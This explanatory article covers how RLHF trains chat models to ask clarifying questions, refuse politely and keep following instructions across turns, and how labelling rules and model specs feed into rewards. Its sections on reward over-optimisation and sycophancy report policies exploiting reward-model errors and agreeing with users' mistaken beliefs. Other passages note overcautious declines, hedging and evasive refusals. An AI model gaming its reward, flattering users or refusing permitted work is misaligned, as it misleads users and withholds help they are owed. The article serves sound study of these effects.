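# How RLHF produces clarifying questions, polite refusals and multi-turn instruction following in chat models

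## What is RLHF, and how is it applied to conversation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare two or more outputs and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores outputs accordingly, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that score well. The method suits tasks where most people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down what makes it good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, used it for summarising and for following written instructions, and then built chatbots with it. OpenAI released the best known of these, ChatGPT, to the public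 on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

Chat models sometimes ask what a user means, decline some requests politely and with a reason, and keep following instructions over many messages. RLHF has shaped all three habits, though some more than others, and much of the difference depends on what people compare when they judge.

### From continuing text to taking turns

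A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and other topics, like an encyclopedia's entry for the year. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. A base model may not even answer a plain question. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a likely kind of text.

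The base model in the first example had the fact, but no indication that the text came from somebody waiting for an answer. The chat template supplies that indication. It is a short piece of code that turns a list of messages, each with a role, into one continuous text. The system message, if there is one, comes first and holds background or standing instructions from whoever runs the service, such as today's date or an instruction to talk like a pirate. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages come from the model. The template puts a special marker and the name of the role before each message and another marker after it. It ends the text with the opening marker of an assistant message. The model continues from there, as it would continue any text, until it produces the closing marker. The software then stops the model, and the user can write again.

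When the user writes again, the template formats the whole conversation with the new message at the end. The model's input for a tenth reply therefore differs from the input for a first reply only in how much text it contains. An instruction from the second message is still in the input for the tenth reply, but whether the model follows it depends on training.

### Three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the recipe that later work followed. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from the base model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

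The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but trainers usually leave the prompt out of the training loss so that it learns to write replies and not users' messages. For conversations, Lambert explains that trainers can include only the last assistant message in the loss, or every assistant message. They can also split a long conversation into several examples, each with one reply to learn and everything before it as context.

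Imitation teaches the model one acceptable reply per prompt but not which replies would have been worse. The second stage adds this information with a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair gives a preference label, which is a judgement that one reply is better than another to the same prompt. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number.

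To get from verdicts to numbers, trainers use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B equal to the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, which in a chat means the whole conversation so far, and r is the score. Two replies with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a hundred to every score would not change the model's predictions. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting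 the scores so that the contractors' own written replies averaged zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their labellers into five groups and training models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicts a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would.

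The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. It needs prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human labels. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes a reply to a prompt. The reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm shifts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the average score less a penalty:

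$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over replies have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model that the policy started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on a limited range of text, and an unconstrained policy will eventually find replies that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token. For the final InstructGPT models, they also mixed in some training on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several standard language tests.

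This objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Trainers can't compute this policy directly, because that would require summing over every possible reply, so they approximate it with one of several algorithms.

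Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples replies from the policy and compares their rewards with predictions from an additional network, the value function. It then raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also keeps training stable by giving no further benefit for changing a token's probability beyond a set limit on one batch of samples.

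Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the cap and drops the value function. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above so that the policy's own probabilities serve as scores. It then trains directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Lambert describes an odd side effect in which the probabilities of both replies often fall, the rejected one further, and it is not well understood which other replies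 become more probable as a result.

There is strong evidence that these stages make a difference people notice. Labellers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning. This second result is more informative about the training on preferences, because both models had seen the written demonstrations and differed mainly in that training. Ouyang and colleagues also found that a separate set of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to please its own labellers.

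### How OpenAI made the first ChatGPT's dialogue data

InstructGPT was mostly a tool for single requests. Contractors classified 45.6% of the prompts for its reward model as requests for writing and only 8.4% as chat. To train ChatGPT to converse, OpenAI kept the same method but changed the data, according to its announcement of the model (OpenAI, 2022).

For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote entire conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model for the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternative completions of it, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO, and went through the process several times.

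The trainers judged each reply individually, based only on the conversation up to that point. A randomly chosen message may come late in a conversation, and a trainer who has read the earlier turns can mark down a reply that contradicts them or fails to follow the user's earlier requests. But OpenAI's description includes no step in which a trainer continues the conversation from each alternative to see where it leads.

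The reinforcement learning also covers one reply at a time. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, a term for problems with one decision and one payoff. The policy replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the next action is taken. Lambert points out that in standard RLHF the reply does not affect the next prompt, which comes from the dataset. Researchers could treat a conversation as one long episode with many decisions, but usually did not.

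This kind of reward misses nothing when a reply achieves its full purpose immediately. Clarifying questions, polite refusals and multi-turn instruction following differ considerably in how far they meet that condition.

A clarifying question is one the model asks to learn what the user wants before answering. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, a user pastes in some code and writes that it does not work as expected. ChatGPT replies that it is hard to tell why without context, and asks what the code is supposed to do and whether this is all of it. The user answers that it is only a part, that an error never surfaces, and that the channel (a construct for passing data between parts of a program) may be at fault. ChatGPT then proposes closing a channel that the pasted code already closes. Its question was still useful because the user's reply supplied details missing from the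 first message.

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. In a flat refusal, the model says only that it cannot help. In a polite one, it says that it won't help with using someone else's network without permission, and offers to explain how to ask for guest access or fix the user's own connection. A judge can compare the two replies almost entirely from their text.

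Multi-turn instruction following means continuing to follow instructions from the user or the system message in later turns. Suppose a user asks for metric units throughout, gets a bread recipe, talks for a while about ovens, and then asks for a pancake recipe. The model should give the pancake recipe in grams without being reminded. A judge who sees the full conversation can catch a lapse in any one reply, but judging one reply reveals little about whether the conversation as a whole was useful.

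OpenAI wrote in its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT that the dialogue format lets the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests. Among the limitations, it wrote that the model would ideally ask a clarifying question when a query is ambiguous, but "our current models usually guess what the user intended". A code sample on the same page shows that the model could ask, but it did not do so reliably, partly because of how judges treat a question when they see it beside an attempted answer.

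OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT would sometimes comply with harmful instructions, and it used a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content. It also reported that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

### What has changed by 2026

RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Tülu 3, from late 2024, is a useful example because its full recipe is public. It used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on roughly ten thousand prompts with checkable rewards. A program assigns these rewards by testing the reply, such as by checking a sum or running code against tests, without using a model of human preferences. Programs can check some instructions in the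 same way. If a user wants a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, a few lines of code can check the first letters.

Training recipes have since become more complex. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and heavy reinforcement learning, and train one final model to match the specialists on replies the final model writes. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Many teams have also dropped the KL penalty when training models for reasoning.

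AI models now also supply some of the preference labels. In most of the popular public datasets for preference training, a strong AI model picks the better of two replies. Some datasets skip this judging step. The makers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred replies from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, in effect assuming that the larger model's replies would be better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels, so a quirk of the judging model can pass into every model trained on its labels. Academic comparisons often find the two kinds of label about equally useful. The leading companies still guard their human preference data, and they have not disclosed how they combine it with AI labels.

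A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge, usually another model, uses to score a reply. It falls between judging replies by preference and checking them automatically, and developers write rubrics, or have models write them, for prompts where no program could check the answer. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include having exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles are that the prose should be clear and engaging, without needless detail. A rubric can in principle include any quality its author can name, such as whether a refusal gives a reason or whether a reply follows an instruction from an earlier turn.

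## How does a reward score become a conversational habit?

A reward model gives each reply a single score, with no separate scores for asking a question, declining or complying. Training on that score can still change how often a chat model does each of these things, because some kinds of reply tend to score slightly higher than others. A small difference is enough to change the model's behavior if it recurs over thousands of prompts.

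### One round of training

Suppose a user writes only "Can you write a speech for Saturday?" The policy samples eight replies. Two ask what the occasion is, and six assume a wedding and write the speech. The reward model gives the questions 0.7 and 0.9, and the speeches 1.3, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Under GRPO, the best speech therefore gets a relative score, or advantage, of +1.8, the better question gets −0.6, and the weaker question gets −1.8.

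For each reply, the algorithm calculates which small changes to the network's weights would make that reply more probable. It moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the advantage. Both questions scored below average, so after one round the policy is only slightly less likely to respond to this prompt with a question.

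The model is also slightly less likely to ask a clarifying question when someone wants a toast for a friend, or pastes in some code and writes "fix this". The same weights produce every reply, so a change made for one request affects others too, generally most strongly similar ones. This turns a preference about particular replies into a habit, and trainers have limited control over how far the effect spreads.

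OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread further than intended. Some ChatGPT models had started using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which OpenAI traced to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Yet as these mentions became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, where the reward never applied. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the later spread, because goblins also appeared in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training data strengthened the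 habit.

How quickly a habit changes depends on how common it already is, since training can only reinforce replies that the policy samples. If a model asks a question in 20% of its replies to an unclear prompt, about 83% of groups of eight replies will contain at least one question. If it asks in 1%, only about 8% of groups will, and the other groups can't show whether asking would have scored better.

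Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar effect for a simplified policy that chooses among fixed outcomes, with no KL penalty. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a (reward minus the current average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation), training changes their relative probability at the rate

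$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If the model can only ask or answer, and asking earns Δ more than answering, the right-hand side becomes 2p(1−p)Δ, where p is the probability of asking. That is 0.32Δ for a model that asks 20% of the time and 0.02Δ for one that asks 1% of the time, so the rarer habit changes sixteen times more slowly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising average reward makes a policy collapse onto a few outcomes even when several are equally good. But if all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. A common outcome gains on an equally good but rarer one only while some worse outcome still has a nonzero probability.

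### Where training is heading

With a KL penalty in the objective, training has a definite destination, the ideal policy π\* introduced earlier. It gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and a few lines of algebra show why. Writing the reward r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) lets the two parts of the objective, J(π), merge into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

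Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The policy does not affect β log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π\*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training on the penalised reward is therefore the same as training the policy to match this target. If the target has little variety, a policy that loses its variety is correctly optimising the objective.

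Z cancels when comparing two kinds of reply, which leaves a simple rule for a model that can either ask or answer:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{ask})}{\pi^*(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{ask})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{ask}} - r_{\text{answer}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that before RLHF a model asks a question on 20% of unclear prompts (odds of 0.25), and that labellers prefer a question to a direct answer 45% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20. With β at 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds by e⁻², or about 0.13. The odds fall to about 0.034, so the optimal policy asks about 3% of the time. If labellers instead prefer the question 55% of the time, the gap is +0.20, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the policy asks about 65% of the time.

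Training multiplies the policy's odds of asking a clarifying question by the labellers' odds of preferring one, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a small majority among labellers produces a large change in how often the policy asks. The table shows the share of unclear prompts on which the optimal policy asks, starting from 20% in every case.

| β | Labellers prefer the question 45% of the time | 50% | 55% |
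|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 20% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0.45% | 20% | 93% |

If a dataset has only 100 comparisons between a clarifying question and an answer to the same unclear prompt, the standard error is five points, so indifferent labellers could easily choose the question 45% or 55% of the time by chance. Preference datasets are far larger than that, but these comparisons may be a small part of them.

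The middle column doesn't change because replies with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. The starting rate also matters when labellers do favour questions. If they prefer the question 55% of the time and β is 0.1, a model that asks questions 1% of the time before training asks them only about 7% of the time afterwards.

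The KL penalty still allows such large swings because they add little divergence. Going from 20% to 3% adds 0.12 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones), and going from 20% to 65% adds 0.48. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of early chat assistants at Anthropic, reports that the divergence in its runs typically stayed below 100. A policy can gain or lose a habit of this kind well within that range.

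### What the example simplifies

The calculation assumes that all questions earn one reward and all answers another, but the rewards for real replies vary within each group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in general, whether a class of replies becomes more common depends on its average value of exp(r/β), so a class with a higher average reward can still become less common.

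Suppose one question in ten is excellent and scores 0.5 above a direct answer, while the other nine are generic and score 0.3 below it. Labellers would still prefer the question about 45% of the time overall. At β = 1, the model asks slightly less than before, on 17% of unclear prompts. At β = 0.1, it asks on 79% of them, and nearly all its questions are excellent. In the original example, with the same overall preference and β = 0.1, it asked on only 3%. Under strong optimisation, how often the model asks therefore depends heavily on whether the policy sometimes samples a very good question, and not only on labellers' average preference.

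Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict changes in sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled N replies from a supervised model and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure known as best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the prompts where correction did. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart. The best-of-N result is stronger evidence for the mechanism because the same procedure increased or decreased sycophancy depending on which kind of reply scored higher.

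The other simplification is that training reaches the optimum. Bai and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty at 0.001, where a gap of −0.20 would multiply the odds of asking by e to the power −200. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that at such a low weight the optimal policy in effect has a single solution left. Actual runs stop long before that point. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty had little influence for most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The length of the run, the learning rate and PPO's cap on each update presumably limited the change in practice. The formula is therefore useful for predicting which way a habit will move and how sensitive it is to labellers' preferences, but it poorly predicts how often a particular model will ask.

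### Which words get the credit

The policy chooses a reply one token at a time but receives only one reward, when the reply is complete. Working out how much each token contributed to that reward is called credit assignment. Bai and colleagues used a discount factor of 1, which means that a token's credit does not shrink with its distance from the reward.

GRPO uses the crudest solution and gives every token in a reply the same advantage. A "Sure" at the start gets the same push as the sentence that made the reply good. This works because, over many samples, a word that appears equally often in good and bad replies gets pushed up about as often as down, while a word that appears mainly in good ones keeps a net gain. Words that merely accompany good replies gain too, so training can reinforce a harmless verbal tic along with the style that earns high scores.

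PPO's value function helps assign credit more precisely within a reply, because it predicts the final score from each point in the text. In the speech example, the prediction might be 1.0 before the reply begins and 0.8 once the words "What's the occasion" have appeared. PPO then attributes most of the shortfall to those words, which turned the reply into a question. For conversational habits, the first few tokens often matter most. A reply that opens with "Here's" will probably be an attempt, one that opens with "Which" a question, and one that opens with "I can't" a refusal. Changing the probabilities of these openings therefore changes how often the model attempts the task, asks a question or refuses.

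Training also covers only one reply at a time, so a reply earns no credit for what happens in later turns. Bai and colleagues planned to train on several turns, but noted that this would need a separate model to write the human's messages.

Suppose the speech turns out to be for the retirement of a colleague who hates fuss. A clarifying question would have revealed this, and the next reply could have been exactly right. Guessing and writing a wedding speech would have annoyed the user, who would have had to start again. Neither outcome affects the first reply's score, because the reward model has already assigned it. The score reflects later turns only to the extent that labellers imagined what would follow and the reward model learned to predict their judgements. Similarly, if a bad decision in the third reply ruins the seventh, training makes the seventh less likely but does not penalise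 the third.

Training on single replies has another drawback. Bai and colleagues used dialogues from other models as prompts, but a deployed assistant has to continue conversations it helped write. When crowdworkers talked with the trained models, they preferred the later versions by a smaller margin than the reward model had predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this gap to the difference between the training dialogues and the models' own conversations.

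### When the score rises and the replies do not improve

The rest of the discrepancy points to over-optimisation, in which the policy gains score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

Some reward model errors are well known, including a bias towards longer replies. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compare a brief, correct reply about why leaves change colour with a long one that opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". A widely used reward model scored the long reply slightly higher. On a standard test, the same model picked the better of two replies 95% of the time when the better one was longer, but 78% of the time when it was shorter. The policy can learn such a bias. After Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on this reward model's choices, its replies were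 about 20% longer than before. Since a clarifying question is usually shorter than an attempted answer, a bias towards length would lower its score however useful the question was.

Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their comparison data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to monitor progress. Any quirk the train model had learned from its half of the data should be missing from the test model. The two models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model's scores rose above the test model's, which means that part of the apparent progress came from exploiting the train model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

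This is good evidence that over-optimisation happens, but it is a weak measure of how much. Both reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so they may share errors that the comparison cannot detect, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A gap between the two scores does not show that the replies got worse. The policies could also write at most 32 tokens, which is enough for a question or a brief refusal but not for most full answers. The same team separately blamed over-optimisation for its earlier models' evasive replies to sensitive questions.

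Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They then sampled up to 8,192 replies per prompt, selected the one a small model scored highest, and scored that reply with the large model. The design follows a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which true reward rose at first and then fell with further optimisation.

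Aouad and colleagues also proved, for an idealised version of the problem, an upper limit on the true improvement that any policy can achieve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among replies, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit. More comparisons can raise it, but only slowly. Even with p equal to 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second term's limit by only about 37%.

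The measured peaks in true reward fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise had flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, growth with the logarithm of M fitted almost as well as growth with its square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. Aouad and colleagues selected among sampled replies and did not train a policy. All their prompts were first messages, so they did not test how the limit behaves deep in a conversation.

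Reply quality does not always rise and then fall as a policy trains against a reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that is wrong by the same amount on every reply. It still ranks replies perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour replies that the policy can produce more of, and accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably reveal this. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better on validation tests than those that answer immediately, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

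The old reward model had little data on high-scoring replies, so Bai and colleagues collected new labels on the trained policy's own replies, retrained the reward model and repeated the process roughly every week. In a controlled test with two datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included such replies. As the policies improved over successive rounds, however, their replies became harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on pairs from the original models, but only 67% on pairs from the policies trained in later rounds.

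## Who decides which reply is better?

A reward model reproduces somebody's standard, and for InstructGPT part of that standard was written down. Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers instructions, which they revised during the project, and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. The excerpt they published comes from the version for the final evaluations, so the labellers may have followed somewhat different wording when they produced the training data.

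### Two instructions that can conflict

The marks of a helpful reply listed in the excerpt include asking for clarification if an instruction is too confusing, and explaining why it is confusing. They also include answering the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. Usually it is obvious which applies. If someone asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the best reply gives 1921 and adds that the prize was for other work. If someone pastes in half a sentence and a row of numbers, the best reply is a question, because there is nothing to guess from.

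The request for a speech on Saturday is harder to judge because the user clearly wants a speech but hasn't named the occasion. A labeller could reasonably decide that the line about clarification does not apply, assume the most likely occasion, and prefer the best wedding speech. But the same list also includes a warning against replies that assume context the user never gave. For example, a model writing a polite answer to an email should not make up that the user is busy now but free next weekend. (An email to Socrates is different, since making things up is part of the task.) A speech for a real event is closer to the polite email, so another labeller could just as reasonably prefer the clarifying question. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest imagining which reply one would rather get from a customer assistant, which leaves the choice to the labeller's taste.

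The labeller also cannot check which guess about the user's intent was right. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers did not write the customers' prompts and could not see the context behind them, so their reading of a request may differ from what the user intended.

Labellers' notes on the prompts show how often such cases came up:

| Prompts that labellers marked as | Reward model training set | Supervised training set |
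|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Containing sensitive content | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Containing explicit constraints (other than safety ones) | 26.3% | 25.6% |

The 7.9% amounts to roughly 2,600 prompts, which would yield between roughly 16,000 and 94,000 comparisons, depending on how many replies labellers ranked for each prompt. Only comparisons in which one of the two replies asks a question teach the reward model about asking. Ouyang and colleagues also told labellers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This probably removed many of the prompts on which a question would clearly have been the better reply, and left the ones on which a guess seemed acceptable.

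### One standard for training, another for the final test

The labellers' standard for refusals changed during the project. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about".

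If a user wants to get into a neighbour's wireless network, working instructions should beat a polite refusal under the training priorities, but the refusal should usually win under the evaluation priorities. The evaluation instructions made an exception only if the other reply was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

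The researchers left refusals out of training because they expected that a model taught to refuse might over-generalise and decline innocuous requests, and that different applications would need different limits. They also stopped asking labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful, because answering took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. Because the training labels favoured following instructions, the finished model followed most of them even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

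Labelling instructions can also produce unintended habits. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, but they did not test this by changing the instructions.

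### The current standards for GPT and Claude

Developers now publish long documents, often called model specs, about how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have taken up the practice, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write a spec.

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and revises it often. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision that reorganises the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises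 as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor. Under the October text, GPT should respond to an ambiguous request by covering all the likely meanings where possible and asking for clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed asking clarifying questions as a guideline in the earlier February 2025 version, which made it a weak default that context could override without the user saying anything.

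The Spec has firm limits that neither users nor developers can lift, but many doubtful requests don't violate them. For these, OpenAI wants GPT to warn the user rather than refuse, and GPT can also offer a safer alternative. If a user wants to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which is a risk in the old instruction to answer the question the user meant to ask.

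A chain of command determines which instructions count. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what developers allow. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform GPT's understanding of what a user wants. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should not over-generalise from this history or let it override the details of a request. If a user who previously asked for metric recipes now wants one in cups, GPT should use cups.

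The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers the same questions. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Waiting for an answer during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. The best time to stop and ask is just before a destructive action.

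When Claude declines, it should say so, and it must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. Anthropic doesn't always require it to give reasons. Claude can also help with part of the task or suggest a safer route to the same goal. It generally gives the most trust to instructions from Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users, but this ranking is not strict. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

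In both schemes, an instruction's authority depends mainly on who gave it. A user's request for metric units should therefore apply as much in the tenth reply as in the third, unless the user has changed it or a developer's instructions rule it out.

The bigger difference is in style. Mowshowitz says the Spec sets out principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Rules are easier to turn into labels because a judge can check whether a reply broke one. Judging character requires working out what a person of good character would have written, and two judges may disagree about that.

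### From a document to a score

A model spec affects training only once a person or a model uses it to judge replies. Developers can give labellers the relevant passages, or they can turn the passages into a rubric for a judge model, an approach with roots in Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI. The judge can score a reply against the rubric, with the total serving directly as the reward, or it can use the rubric to compare two replies and produce a preference label.

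Somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose a rubric for the Saturday speech gives 3 points for inventing no facts about the event, 2 for text the user can use straight away, and 1 for brevity. A bare question about the occasion earns 4 points, and a full wedding speech earns 2. If the rubric instead gives 1 point for inventing nothing, 4 for usable text, and still 1 for brevity, the question earns 2 and the wedding speech earns 4. Both rubrics are fair readings of a document in which both care and usefulness matter. A third reply, a speech with blanks for the name and occasion followed by a question about them, earns 5 under either rubric and is close to what the October Spec recommends for ambiguous requests.

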